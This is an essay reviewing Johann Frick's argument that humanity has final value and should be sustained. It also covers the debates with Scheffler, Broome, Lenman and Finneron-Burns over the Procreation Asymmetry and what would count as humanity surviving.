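# Johann Frick on whether humanity's survival has final value

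## Johann Frick and the question of why humanity should survive

Johann Frick is a moral philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley. He works on the ethics of creating people, what the living owe to future generations, and when one person may expose another to risk. In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), he argues that people have moral reason to keep humanity going because humanity is valuable for its own sake. Most philosophers who have defended a duty to prevent extinction appeal instead to the happy lives future people would live.

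Frick finished his doctoral dissertation at Harvard in September 2014. T. M. Scanlon and Frances Kamm advised it, and Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) posed many of the problems Frick has worked on since, was the third member of the committee. The dissertation won a prize, according to Harvard University's *Johann Frick awarded Carrier Prize*. Frick had already joined Princeton in the spring of 2014, with a joint post in philosophy and the Center for Human Values. He became an associate professor in July 2020 and resigned effective 1 July 2021 to take a position at Berkeley, according to Princeton University's *Faculty members submit resignations* (2021). One Princeton web page still lists him there, but it is out of date, since he was giving talks as a Berkeley philosopher in April and September 2026.

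Most of Frick's work on these subjects is in three papers. "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) is about imposing risk, "On the Survival of Humanity" is about extinction, and "Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry" (2020) sets out a theory of when a person's well-being gives others a reason to act. All three go back to his years as a student. The first chapter of his dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014), has the same title as the 2020 paper. The last chapter contains the survival argument, and the bibliography lists the paper on risk as an unpublished manuscript.

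### The Procreation Asymmetry and the problem it makes

Frick's subject is population ethics, the ethics of choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. A couple makes such a choice when deciding whether to have a child, as does a government when setting climate policy, because over decades such policies change which people are born. Frick planned to use both kinds of case in an introductory talk listed in Bay Area Science's *UC Berkeley Energy and Resources Group Seminar* (2026).

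If a couple can foresee that any child of theirs would suffer so much that its life would not be worth living, nearly everyone thinks it would be seriously wrong to have the child. If the child would be happy, the couple may have it, but few people think they act against a strong moral reason if they decide not to. The Procreation Asymmetry generalises these verdicts: a life's foreseeable misery is a reason not to create it, but its foreseeable happiness is no reason to create it. Jan Narveson, who first discussed the idea in 1967, wrote that we want to make people happy but are "neutral about making happy people", a phrase Frick still uses in his 2026 talk *The Value of Life, the Value of Virtue*. On a weaker version, a possible child's happiness is some reason to create it, but a much slighter one than misery is against creating it. Frick mainly defends the stronger version.

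Frick wrote his argument about humanity's survival to answer an objection to the claim that a possible person's happiness is no reason to create that person. The objection is that anyone who accepts this claim cannot explain why extinction matters, since the same seems to hold for everyone who might live in the next million years. James Lenman had concluded in "On Becoming Extinct" (2002) that, from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no difference whether humanity ends sooner or later.

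Frick finds this conclusion so hard to believe that, if it really followed, it might refute the Procreation Asymmetry. Whether it follows depends on what else could make extinction bad. One explanation appeals to people now alive, whose plans and attachments depend on there being others after them. Another, which Frick calls the Argument from Additional Lives, appeals to the happy lives future people would have, but the Procreation Asymmetry rules it out. His own proposal, the Argument from Final Value, is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, apart from its usefulness to anyone, and that the right response to this value is to sustain humanity. This gives us a pro tanto reason to do so, which is a reason that can be outweighed. Frick thinks it would be outweighed, or would no longer apply, if conditions became so bleak that future lives would not be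 worth living.

If the concerns of people now alive were explanation enough, there would be little need for Frick's proposal.

### Scheffler's collective afterlife

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, presented the best-known account of those concerns in lectures at Berkeley and then in the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012), who does not believe that anyone survives death, uses "afterlife" to mean that other people will go on living after one has died. Philosophers now call this the collective afterlife.

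Scheffler asks his listeners to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would be dismayed even though they would not be there to see it, so they must care about more than their own experiences. He also thinks few would try to work out whether the loss of all joy and friendship outweighs the end of all torture and oppression. He takes this dismay to show that valuing anything involves wanting it to last and seeing reasons to help it last.

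The doomsday scenario would also change how people lived in the meantime. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer knows that success may be a long way off and that the benefit lies in sparing many people over a long period. With the asteroid coming, she may well see no point in going on. Scheffler accepts that it makes sense to give up a goal that has become impossible. But people cheerfully work for goals they expect others to reach only after they themselves are dead, and he finds it surprising that the death of everyone else would make that work pointless when their own death does not.

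Part of the horror of doomsday is that it kills the people one loves. To set this aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Nobody need die early, but there will be no one after the last generation. James imagines an apathetic population for whom even sex, food and music have lost much of their appeal, and Scheffler finds this plausible enough to build on. His afterlife conjecture is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities and would no longer see reason to pursue them. He points out that no government treats it as an emergency that everyone now alive will be dead before long, yet the failure of strangers to be born would be a catastrophe. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of people whom nobody yet knows matters more to the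 living than their own survival.

The evidence for the conjecture is a novel and some introspection, as Scheffler more or less admits when he stipulates that it is true. He considers the possibility that James's characters despair only because they grew up expecting humanity to continue, and answers that people who had always known they would be the last would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start. Susan Wolf was not persuaded, and a review of *Death and the Afterlife* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* treats her reply, published in the same volume, as the most interesting of the responses. Wolf grants that the news would be disorienting, but sees no good reason why people should not in time "snap out of it" and go on making beautiful things and helping one another. Her point is about how people ought to react, so even a correct prediction of despair does not answer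 it. If she is right, the living have less at stake in the collective afterlife than Scheffler supposes.

### Frick's reply

Frick does not dispute the conjecture. He allows that self-interest explains some of the concern about extinction, since nobody wants to belong to the generation that is violently wiped out, and that Scheffler has identified less selfish reasons as well. But he objects that these reasons do not extend far enough into the future. Scheffler had argued that people want a "personalized" relation to the future, in which friends, children or compatriots remember them or carry on what they cared about, so that dying is more like leaving a party early. But the friends will die too, and the traditions will change beyond recognition, so Frick expects this concern to fade within a few generations. Yet some precautions against extinction, such as the search for large asteroids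 heading for Earth, concern events that in all likelihood will not happen for many centuries, if not thousands of years. If there are good reasons for taking these precautions, the main ones must be of another kind.

The asteroid example does not separate concern for the distant future from self-protection. A search for an asteroid due in three thousand years may also find one due in ten, so the people who pay for it get some protection for themselves. Frick needs the further judgment that guarding against the distant impact would be worthwhile even if there were no chance of a near one. Many people make that judgment, but someone who already doubts that the far future matters does not have to accept it.

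One might also extend Scheffler's account to give each generation a reason to spare the next from living through humanity's end. The living care about their grandchildren, whose lives will go badly unless they too can count on successors, and so on for later generations. But humanity will end at some point, and some generation will have to live through it. The extended account does not explain why it would be better for this to happen to people in a hundred thousand years than to people in five hundred.

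Frick's other case comes from Jonathan Glover's *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977). In it, everyone alive could take a drug that would make them infertile, so that the youngest people now living would be the last. The drug would also make them happy enough to more than compensate for this. Glover thinks it would be wrong to take the drug, and Frick agrees. Since the people who take it would be better off, their own interests cannot explain why it would be wrong.

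Scheffler, who holds that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside, could reply that the drug leaves its takers content with activities that have lost their point, so that no amount of bliss really makes up for the loss. Frick's version of the case stipulates that the bliss does make up for the loss. Even with that granted, the case shows only that the wrong does not lie in a cost to the takers, and leaves open what the wrong consists in. Glover himself defended the Argument from Additional Lives, and Frick shares his verdict but rejects that explanation of it.

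### Love of humanity

Scheffler returned to the subject in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), and Frick's objection fits this book less well. In their review, *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Meijers and Wolters (2020) set out the four kinds of reason that Scheffler now distinguishes. Reasons of interest, the familiar kind, arise because people want to lead lives full of worthwhile activity, and much of that activity needs a human future. Reasons of reciprocity arise because future people depend on the living for the conditions they will inherit, while the living depend on future people for confidence that what they do is worth doing. Reasons of valuation come from the other things that would vanish along with humanity, including the practice of valuing anything. Reasons of love arise because, Scheffler argues, people would grieve at the end of humanity,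 and not only for their interrupted projects.

Reasons of interest do seem to fade as Frick describes. A cancer researcher needs there to be patients in the next century, but it is hard to see how her work would lose its point if humanity died out in the year 12000. Reciprocity rests on the same dependence, so it fades too. Love of humanity need not fade, however. A person's concern for her grandchildren or her country is naturally limited in time, but someone who loves humanity has no obvious reason to love it only until 2200. Scheffler therefore wants the chain of generations to continue indefinitely. His lectures had already shown signs of this view. He said there that the continuation of human life matters to people "in its own right", and he chose the infertility scenario precisely because no loved one dies early in it. Frick's 2014 summary mentions only the personalized relation to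 the future and the survival of cherished values and traditions, so it omits the part of Scheffler's position that can best withstand Frick's objection.

The two philosophers are therefore closer than Frick's reply suggests. Neither thinks that a thing's value is in itself a reason to bring more of it into existence. Both hold that valuing something normally involves wanting to preserve it, and Frick quotes an earlier article of Scheffler's in support. They disagree about where the reason to preserve humanity comes from. For Scheffler, people have reasons to sustain humanity chiefly because they have come to value it. If a generation stopped caring, and lived comfortably without children and untroubled by the thought of being the last, most of these reasons would lapse for them. Scheffler does recognise some reasons that don't depend on attachment, but he regards them as weaker. On Frick's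 view, that generation would still have reason to sustain humanity, and would be failing to respond to a value that exists whether or not they feel it.

In a footnote to the lectures, Scheffler mentions a related view, that human existence has such great impersonal value that any outcome in which it continues is better than every outcome in which it does not. He says he does not find this very plausible. But that view is far stronger than Frick's, since Frick allows that the reason to sustain humanity can be outweighed.

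They also differ over whether the reasons are moral. Scheffler presents his as mostly non-moral, and Meijers and Wolters think this makes them rather slight. They point out that people in rich countries probably have non-moral reasons to care about global poverty, but that these reasons would be trivial next to the badness and wrongness of poverty itself. They also suspect that the other three kinds of reason rest on love, and doubt that one can say whether people are correct to love humanity without relying on some moral commitment.

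Hilary Greaves raised the same doubt more forcefully in *Scheffler, Samuel. Why Worry About Future Generations?* She accepts that Scheffler shows people do care about the future of humanity, but objects that a reader who began by asking why anyone should worry about future generations will now ask why anyone should love humanity, and that the two questions "are not so very different". The objection is a little unfair to Scheffler, who thinks that people have reasons to preserve what they value only insofar as they are right to value it. But he says much less about why they are right to value humanity, and Frick's appeal to final value would fill that gap. Greaves would appeal instead to the welfare of all the people who could still live, at least ten thousand trillion of them on what she calls a fairly conservative estimate. Frick cannot accept that answer without giving up the Procreation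 Asymmetry.

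## Whether creating more happy people makes the world better

Greaves's appeal to all the people who could still live is a form of the Argument from Additional Lives. Step by step, the argument has three premises:

1. Other things equal, an extra life worth living makes the world better.
2. If humanity survives, vast numbers of people will have such lives who would otherwise never exist.
3. People have a moral reason to bring about a better world rather than a worse one.

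It follows that people have a moral reason to keep humanity going, and a very strong one if the numbers are anything like Greaves's. Frick attacks only premise 1. He can grant premise 2 as long as the future is not too bleak. He does not need to deny premise 3, because he holds in his dissertation that how good an outcome is depends on the reasons people have for bringing it about.

Premise 1 is about value, whereas the Procreation Asymmetry is about reasons. Frick therefore adds an evaluative version of the Asymmetry, on which a miserable life makes the world worse but a happy life does not make it better. He thinks this version is true because the version about reasons is true, so his case against premise 1 rests on his account of those reasons.

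Many people reject premise 1 before they hear any theory. John Broome argued for almost fifteen years against what he calls the Intuition of Neutrality, the claim that adding a person with a worthwhile life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself, yet he admits that he still finds it intuitive. He also points out that when people judge how much safer roads are worth, they ignore the descendants survivors will have, although the descendants' well-being would far exceed the survivors' own. But not everyone shares the intuition. In an experiment that Dean Spears published in 2020, nearly three-quarters of participants said there were reasons to create people just because those people would be happy. Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, thinks that confounding factors invalidate this result, but he still considers the intuition too contested to accept without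 an argument.

### Why the Asymmetry is hard to explain

Frick thinks a defence of the Asymmetry will look ad hoc unless it answers two questions. The first is why there is no moral reason to create a happy person. Saving a person's life is good for that person, which gives others a moral reason to do it, and coming into existence with a happy life also seems good for a person, at least in the sense that the good things in the life outweigh the bad. The second is why a child's foreseeable happiness does not count in favour of creating the child, if foreseeable misery counts against it.

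It must also address Parfit's Non-Identity Problem. Suppose a woman has decided to have a child. Depending on when she conceives, she will have either a moderately happy child or a different, very happy child, and choosing the happier child requires no sacrifice from her. Almost everyone thinks she has a strong reason to choose the happier one. Yet the less happy child would have no complaint, since its life would be well worth living and it could not have had a better one.

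Philosophers have tried to explain the Asymmetry by limiting whose well-being counts. If only people who already exist count, there is no reason to create a happy child, but there is also no objection to creating a miserable one. If only people who ever actually live count, every available choice can turn out to be wrong. Frick imagines someone who must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. Whichever she creates, only that person's suffering counts, so she should have created the other. Ben Bradley has described, without endorsing, a third view that counts everyone's misery but only the happiness of people who will exist whatever one does. This view captures both halves of the Asymmetry, but it gives a woman choosing between two possible happy children no reason to prefer the happier one, because neither will exist whatever she does.

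Total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of well-being, get the woman's case right but have to give up the Asymmetry. Frick concludes that the debate has focused on whose well-being matters when it should have focused on how well-being matters.

### People and promises

Utilitarians hold that the right response to anything good is to bring about as much of it as possible. On this view, it makes no deep difference whether extra well-being goes to someone who already exists or to someone new. Frick finds that hardly any other value works like this. Justice matters a great deal, but it would be absurd to have children so that more people would treat one another justly. Similarly, the fact that someone would keep a promise is not by itself a reason to make it, because her reason to keep it depends on having made it to someone.

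Frick thinks reasons to make people happy have the same structure. People's well-being matters because people matter, and a person matters because she has moral status, which her characteristics give her. Someone who never exists has no characteristics, so the absence of her happiness is not a moral concern. If there had been a reason to create her, failing to act on it would have been a moral concern, so there was no such reason.

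This argument is appealing partly because of Frick's complaint that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable containers for well-being. But that complaint conflates two issues, since one can hold that each person's well-being matters separately, for that person's own sake, and still think there is a reason to create people who would enjoy it. The view Parfit called the Wide Total Principle, for example, holds that the reason to create a happy person is that doing so benefits her. Frick accepts that this view avoids some of the problems with utilitarianism. The complaint about containers doesn't apply to it, so the case against it depends entirely on the argument about people who never exist.

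That argument has a gap. By the same reasoning, if a possible person never exists, there is nobody for whose sake one could welcome the absence of her misery. Yet it should not follow that there was no reason to avoid creating her. Frick can answer that the reason comes from the world in which she exists and suffers. But a happy person also exists in the world where she is happy, and it is hard to see why she could not be the source of a reason in favour of that world. Frick has shown that nobody is wronged or deprived if a happy person is never born. To conclude that there is no reason to create her, he has to assume that whenever one fails to act on a reason to benefit someone, there is something to regret on her behalf, which a defender of premise 1 will deny.

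### The oxygen mask

So far Frick has argued only for the half of the Asymmetry that concerns happiness. To cover misery as well, he asks what it is to be subject to a standard. A climber on Mount Everest needs a working oxygen mask. Lacking one is a reason not to climb, but having one is no reason to climb, since she could equally well stay at home, where she doesn't need it. Similarly, being unable to walk your dog tomorrow is a reason for me not to promise that I will, but being free tomorrow is no reason to promise.

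Frick says we have a moral reason to make it true that, if we create a person, that person's life is at least worth living. We can meet this requirement by creating nobody or by creating someone whose life is worth living. If any child a couple had would have an irredeemably miserable life, they can meet it only by not having a child, so they have a reason not to have one. If their child would be happy, they meet it whether or not they have the child, so the requirement gives them no reason to have it.

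Frick calls the reason wide-scope because it covers the whole conditional. If it were narrow-scope, one would have a reason to make a person's life worth living only after creating her. That would be too late to count against creating a child whose suffering nobody can relieve, such as one with Tay-Sachs disease.

Wide-scope reasons raise a logical difficulty, because a reason to make a conditional true does not ordinarily yield a reason to do one particular thing. Similarly, it is necessarily true that if a glass contains water, it contains something, but it does not follow that a glass with water in it necessarily contains something. Building on work by Patricia Greenspan, Frick adds two rules for facts that a person can no longer alter. Once the parents have created the child, they have a plain reason to make its life worth living. If nothing they do could make its life worth living, they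 have a plain reason not to create it. Aaron notices that these rules are too narrow, because they do not cover outcomes that people can foresee and could still alter. For example, a couple who could raise a child well, but who know they will neglect it until its life is wretched, also have a reason not to have it.

### Whether the explanation assumes what it should explain

That problem looks fixable with a broader rule. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) raise a more serious objection in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*. They find Frick's account more plausible than its predecessors, but argue that it works only by relying on a further, unexplained asymmetry that in effect restates the original. They do not think the wide-scope requirement helps.

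Aaron makes the complaint precise by setting Frick's requirement beside a mirror image, which says that one has a reason to make it *false* that, if one creates a person, one does not make her happy. A conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part false, so the only way to comply is to create someone and make her happy. Anyone who accepts both requirements therefore has a reason to avoid creating miserable lives and a reason to create happy ones. Both requirements mention the person's existence in the same way, so Frick cannot reject the mirror image by saying that reasons must be conditional. He also cannot reject it for conflicting with the Asymmetry, since the Asymmetry is what he set out to explain.

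Frick anticipates some of this. He says that starting from the idea of a standard would beg the question, because that idea is already lopsided, so he first argues that there is no reason to create happy people. His case therefore doesn't rest on the requirement alone, but it does depend on the argument about people who never exist, which still has its gap. Frick's account also seems open to his own objection to Melinda Roberts's rival solution, which he dismisses because it fits the Asymmetry without giving any deeper explanation of it.

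Aaron thinks the analogies fall well short of showing that asymmetries of this kind arise wherever something matters, which might still have helped Frick's argument. If you are going to bring your friend cookies anyway, promising beforehand usually adds nothing good, but promising and then failing to turn up adds something bad. Someone who thinks good things should be promoted can therefore accept everything Frick says about promises. A happy life is different, because it is good for the person who lives it. The example of justice doesn't help Frick either. If treating people justly matters only because it makes their lives go better, then creating people who would live justly is one way of creating people whose lives are good for them, and a utilitarian who sees a reason to create people with good lives will also see a reason to create people who would live justly.

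In his April 2026 talk, Frick extended the account to virtue and to desire, which is a natural case for him. Suppose that a person cannot scratch her own nose, and that you could make her want you to scratch it. You have a reason not to give her this desire if you won't satisfy it, but no reason to give it to her merely because you will. Aaron, who discusses this example, replies that she gains nothing from having an itch and then losing it. But when satisfying a desire would bring something good, there is a reason to create it. If learning an instrument would be good for a child, for example, there is a reason to make the child want to play. Frick needs a case in which you could clearly bring about something good for someone and still have no reason to do so, and such a case is hard to find outside procreation.

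### Choosing which child to have

Frick solves the Non-Identity Problem with what he calls the Selection Requirement. If a woman is going to have a child, and can have either a happy child or a different and happier one, she has a reason to have the happier child *rather than* the less happy one. The requirement does not apply when her choice is between a very happy child and no child. Frick contrasts this with ordinary kindness. Someone who can help one of two existing people has a reason to give the larger benefit, but she would also have a reason to help either of them if the other were not there.

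Frick argues that once someone exists, there is reason to want her life to go as well as possible, and to regret it for her sake if it does not, even when it is the best life she could have had. By choosing the happier child, the woman brings the world closer to what she would have reason to want whichever child she had. The argument is ingenious but a little strange, because it implies that we have reason to regret, for the sake of a person with a good life, that she falls short of a level she could never have reached.

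Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, uses a hiring example to show that the underlying principle holds outside procreation. An employer could hire either of two people at the same cost. Both would end up with adequate pay, but one lives in a country with such high taxes that she would receive only a small fraction of her wages. Frick thinks the employer should hire the other candidate, even if the total good done would be the same. Yet he thinks the prospect of paying someone adequately is no reason to hire anyone.

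Aaron suspects that dislike of a greedy tax regime explains people's judgement about the case, and he changes the case to remove it. One freelance designer would receive $4,000 and another $5,000, both clearly adequate. Each will buy the same computer, which costs $2,000 where the first lives and $3,000 where the second lives, and everything else costs the same in both places. In Aaron's experience, people now say that it makes no difference whom one hires. Frick could answer that whether pay is adequate depends on what it buys, in which case the two designers' pay is equally adequate and his principle does not favour either. But then better pay and greater benefit always go together, and the example no longer gives any reason to think that satisfying a standard matters rather than the benefit. The verdict about the woman's two possible children remains as plausible as before, but Frick lacks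 independent support for his explanation of it.

At least one rival explanation also keeps the Asymmetry. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, proposes that people have moral reasons to prevent what is bad for individuals but no direct reasons to promote what is good for them. He counts unfulfilled potential among these bad things and measures it against what human lives in general can be like. A person who dies at thirty after a happy life has missed more of that potential than one who dies happy at seventy, so it is better to create the second person. Aaron presents his theory as purely negative, whereas Frick's seems to turn out that way only on inspection. But Aaron's theory has the awkward consequence that, if some potential always remains unfulfilled, as he is willing to allow, every happy life contains something bad that one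 could have prevented by not creating it.

### Broome's greediness objection

Even if Frick is right about reasons, premise 1 is false only if adding a happy person can leave the world neither better nor worse. A defender of this neutrality has to say that a world with the extra person and a world without them are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equally good. Suppose that one could add a child at a well-being level of 4 or the same child at a level of 5. If each addition left the world exactly as good as before, the two resulting worlds would be equally good, but the world with the happier child is plainly better.

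Broome objects that neutrality of this kind is "greedy" because it can swallow up harms. Suppose a policy makes someone worse off and also leads to the birth of an extra person. If the extra person makes the worlds incommensurate, the outcome may be no worse than before, despite the harm. Broome thinks that something truly neutral could not have this effect, since one would expect something bad together with something neutral to be bad overall.

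Frick replies that the principle behind this objection leads to a contradiction. The numbers below are levels of well-being, and the fourth person does not exist in world A.

| World | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5 | – |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

From A to B, person 3 loses one unit and a new person is added. A loss and a neutral addition should together be bad, so B is worse than A. From A to C, person 2 gains two units, person 3 loses one, and a new person is added. A net gain and a neutral addition should together be good, so C is better than A, and therefore better than B. But B and C each contain one person at 2, one at 3 and two at 4. They differ only in who has which level, so they must be equally good.

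At least one of the assumptions that lead to the contradiction must be false, but we cannot tell which from the numbers alone. Broome can say that the mistake was to treat adding the new person as neutral, and that the contradiction does not arise without this assumption. Frick therefore needs a reason to give up the principle instead, and that reason cannot depend on his views about population.

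A comparison between artists shows that neutrality can be "greedy", meaning that a neutral change can cancel out a loss, in cases that have nothing to do with population. Suppose that a painter and a musician are both outstanding and neither is the better artist. They are not exactly equal either, since a slightly more accomplished painter would still not be a better artist than the musician. Now suppose we replace this more accomplished painter with the original one, and then replace him with the musician. The first change is for the worse and the second is neutral, yet the musician is not a worse artist than the more accomplished painter. Nobody finds this paradoxical. Incommensurate things normally behave this way, so greediness is not a special defect of neutrality about population.

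It is even more troubling when the loss falls on a person. If births can offset harms, a policy that hurts people now alive might leave the world no worse as long as it also led to enough extra births. Frick can still say that there is a strong reason against such a policy, because the people it hurts exist and matter, and the happiness of the extra people is no reason to create them. That seems right, but it makes it harder for him to hold that the goodness of outcomes follows from people's reasons. Going by reasons alone, one should choose C over A and A over B, yet nothing favours C over B. In the dissertation, Frick ties goodness to the reasons people have under certain conditions, and challenges a version of the principle that how two outcomes compare does not depend on which other outcomes are available. Most economists and many philosophers would be reluctant to give up that principle.

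## The argument that humanity is valuable for its own sake

If the happiness of future people is no reason to create them, Frick needs some other reason to keep humanity going. His Argument from Final Value has two premises:

1. Humanity has final value.
2. If something that can last has final value, responding to it properly includes helping it to survive.

It follows, he thinks, that each generation collectively has a pro tanto moral reason to work for humanity's survival.

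Frick asks readers to grant the first premise and says little in its defence. People already attribute final value to natural wonders, works of art, species, languages and cultures. Frick finds it extremely plausible that humanity has it too, given its capacities for complex language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art and science, and its sense of history. For a fuller defence he refers readers to Holmes Rolston's work on endangered species. A sceptic could say that the art, the science and the individual people are valuable, but that the species adds no further value. One could also object that Frick leaves out humanity's capacity for organised cruelty, though this need not cancel humanity's value, since a culture with a cruel history can still be worth preserving.

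### Cherishing and promoting

The second premise is more contentious. Frick supports it by pointing out that people spend millions every year preserving rare plants and animals, including species of no known scientific or aesthetic interest, and that many organisations try to keep dwindling languages alive. The people who do this think the languages deserve to survive in their own right, and need not believe that speaking them makes anyone better off. Frick also quotes a 2007 article in which Scheffler asks what it would even mean to value things but see no reason to sustain them.

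Frick's other ally is the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when one could replace it with something more valuable. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other*, he did not regard this bias as absolute. In an unpublished draft that Frick quotes, Cohen observes that a person who acquires a valuable thing can sensibly say she will value it until something better comes along, but she cannot in the same way decide to *cherish* it until then, although she might correctly predict that she will.

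Someone who promotes a value wants as much of it in the world as possible, and does not mind which things have it. She would burn one painting to get two slightly better ones. Someone who cherishes a painting cares about that particular painting and wants it to last. Frick counts cherishing, protecting, respecting and savouring a thing among the proper responses to its value.

Not everything valuable needs to be preserved. Christine Korsgaard pointed out to Frick that one can fully appreciate a concert without wanting it to survive. He therefore limits the second premise to things that can last a long time if people look after them, such as objects, species and languages, and suggests that the right attitude to fleeting things is to savour them. But even when something can last, it may not be desirable that it does. Someone who loves a television series that could run for decades may still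 prefer that it end well. Frick has to assume that humanity is more like a language in this respect, so that valuing it involves wanting it to continue.

It is also doubtful whether everything with final value calls for cherishing. Cohen distinguishes valuing something as the particular thing it is from valuing it because of its special relation to oneself, and some of the most persuasive examples involve a special relation. A woman may refuse to swap her grandmother's ring for a finer one, but a museum that sells a minor painting to buy a better one does not obviously fail to appreciate the first. Philosophers who share Cohen's intuition disagree about what justifies it. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three explanations and finds problems with two, including one he calls attitudinal. If only personal attachment made cherishing appropriate, Frick's reason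 would lapse for a generation that had stopped caring about humanity, as most of Scheffler's reasons do. Frick's best evidence that personal attachment is not required is that people give money to save endangered languages with which they have no connection.

Even if the second premise is true, the reason it gives us may not be a moral one. A man who lets a great painting rot in his attic fails to appreciate it, but it is less clear whether he also does something immoral if nobody else wanted to see it.

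### Rhinos and jazz

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, considers an argument much like Frick's and rejects it. He calls it a natural thought that human beings have value from an impersonal point of view, and that they should therefore continue for as long as possible. He objects that the second claim does not follow from the first. If whatever makes white rhinos valuable is a reason to want more generations of them, it should equally be a reason to want more of them now. But as long as there are some white rhinos, it is hard to see why a larger population would be better, so it is also hard to see why more generations would be.

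Some philosophers accept the parallel and draw the opposite conclusion. Gregory Kavka imagined God choosing between a universe with one planet of happy people and a universe with two. He felt strongly that God should create two, and he thought later generations were like the people on the second planet.

Frick rejects the parallel. One can think that Aboriginal Australian culture is valuable and should go on having members without thinking that it should have as many as possible. This reply seems right, and it fits conservation practice. When only a few rhinos are left, people want more of them because a small population is easily wiped out, but this reason weakens once the population is safe.

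Lenman's other objection is that if humanity's value were a reason for humans to exist at any given time, we should regret that there were none in the age of the dinosaurs. We don't, just as hardly anyone regrets that there was no jazz in the sixteenth century, although jazz is wonderful. Frick agrees that we don't regret this, but answers that we would have reason to do so only if final value were something to maximise across space and time. Someone who cherishes humanity wants it to survive, and survival concerns the future of something that already exists. He compares this with people's attitudes to their own lives, where it does not seem incoherent to be indifferent to not having existed five years before one's birth and yet to dread not existing five years from now.

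Frick's reply explains why a concern for humanity's survival would not extend to the age of the dinosaurs, since nothing can survive into a time before it began. But Lenman can still ask why survival should be what matters, and Frick offers little on this beyond the examples that made the second premise attractive. The comparison with one's own life does not help much. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether it is rational to regard the time before our birth differently from the time after our death. Death also deprives the person who dies, whereas Frick says that humanity cannot enjoy life and loses nothing by being discontinued.

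The jazz example is also an easy one for Frick, because nobody can change the sixteenth century. Suppose instead that humanity has died out and that, a thousand years later, visitors from another planet could raise new humans from frozen embryos and teach them human history. Humanity would no longer be there to sustain, yet someone who cherished it would surely want the visitors to do this. Frick could say that they would be restoring something, as the people who revived Cornish restored a language. Nobody feels a comparable need to invent a language that has never existed. The examples therefore still support his view, although they do not explain why having once existed matters so much.

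Frick's answer also works only for people who live at a particular time. Each generation can look ahead and see reason for humanity to last. A being outside time would have no future to look ahead to. If it compared a human history of five hundred centuries with one of five thousand, Frick's argument does not clearly give it a reason to prefer the longer one. Lenman's question was partly about that timeless standpoint. Frick could reply that no one who has to make decisions occupies it.

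### What would have to survive

Frick does not think it is enough for members of the species to go on existing. He imagines each generation laying eggs and vanishing without trace before they hatch, so that nobody ever learns of earlier people. The species survives but loses relationships between parents and children, cultural traditions and the sense of history, and with them much of what made humanity valuable. Frick uses the case to ask what humanity's survival involves but, as Finneron-Burns observes in *'Humanity'*, he does not give a positive answer. That leaves open whether posthuman successors, descended from humans but very different from them, would count.

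Finneron-Burns thinks this causes trouble for Frick's reply to Lenman. Suppose that humanity is simply all the humans there are. Frick says that one can cherish something without wanting more instances of it. There cannot be more instances of humanity, since even people on separate planets would belong to the same one, so she takes him to mean that one can cherish humans without wanting more humans. But humans die, so if cherishing them gives us no reason to create others, we could respond properly to their value and still let humanity end. Frick has told her that he does not intend this. He could avoid it by treating humanity as a set of capacities and achievements, but then humanity might outlast humans, either in minds copied from human brains onto computers or in conscious artificial intelligence.

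Finneron-Burns also compares humanity to a forest, which offers Frick a way to avoid the first of these results. The Great Sphinx can last without anyone building more sphinxes, but a forest lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. Someone who wants to preserve a forest must therefore want new trees, though she need not want more forests or a denser one. This fits Frick's claim that species and cultures should go on having members, however many that may be. The reason to create people then comes from the whole they would belong to. It does not require any particular couple to have a child as long as enough others do, and it does not depend on how happy the child would be, so it is consistent with the Procreation Asymmetry.

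People have children for many reasons, including to carry on a family, and the children still matter for their own sakes once they exist. So although it may seem odd, Frick can want people created for the sake of humanity while accusing utilitarians of treating people as containers for well-being.

The comparison requires Frick to care somewhat about numbers, because three trees are not a forest. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can barely keep themselves alive and cannot rebuild the population. She thinks humanity would already be over. Frick can agree that humanity needs enough people to exist and do well, and still deny that adding more beyond that point makes it more worth preserving. In "On the Survival of Humanity" he says we have reason to ensure that humanity survives "in a flourishing state", which two people could hardly achieve.

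The forest example leaves open whether other beings could take over from humans, because Frick explains humanity's value by listing capacities that other beings might also have. Finneron-Burns cites Nick Bostrom, who defines humanity as intelligent life originating on Earth, and Toby Ord, who would include any new kinds of moral agent that humans gave rise to. Derek Shiller goes further, arguing that people should engineer their own extinction to free resources for artificial minds with better lives. Finneron-Burns resists these views by defining humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. Following Bernard Williams, she defends the inclusion of bodies by arguing that it might not matter from a cosmic point of view which species did science or made art, but it matters to us that ours does. Frick can hardly use this defence, because it makes the reason to preserve humans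 depend on their attachment to their own kind.

Cohen's idea of cherishing serves Frick better. A painting may be valuable because of its composition and colour, but someone who cherishes it will not be content with a different painting in which both are better. Similarly, humanity's capacities could make it valuable without making it replaceable by anything else that has them. Frick also allows that a thing's final value can depend on its relations to other things, so humanity's history could be part of what makes it valuable. On this reading, artificial minds built from scratch would replace humanity rather than continue it, however good their lives were. Uploaded people who remembered their parents and kept up their traditions would be harder to classify, since they would retain much of what the egg-laying generations lack. Making way for a replacement would not necessarily be wrong, because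 the bias Cohen defends is not absolute.

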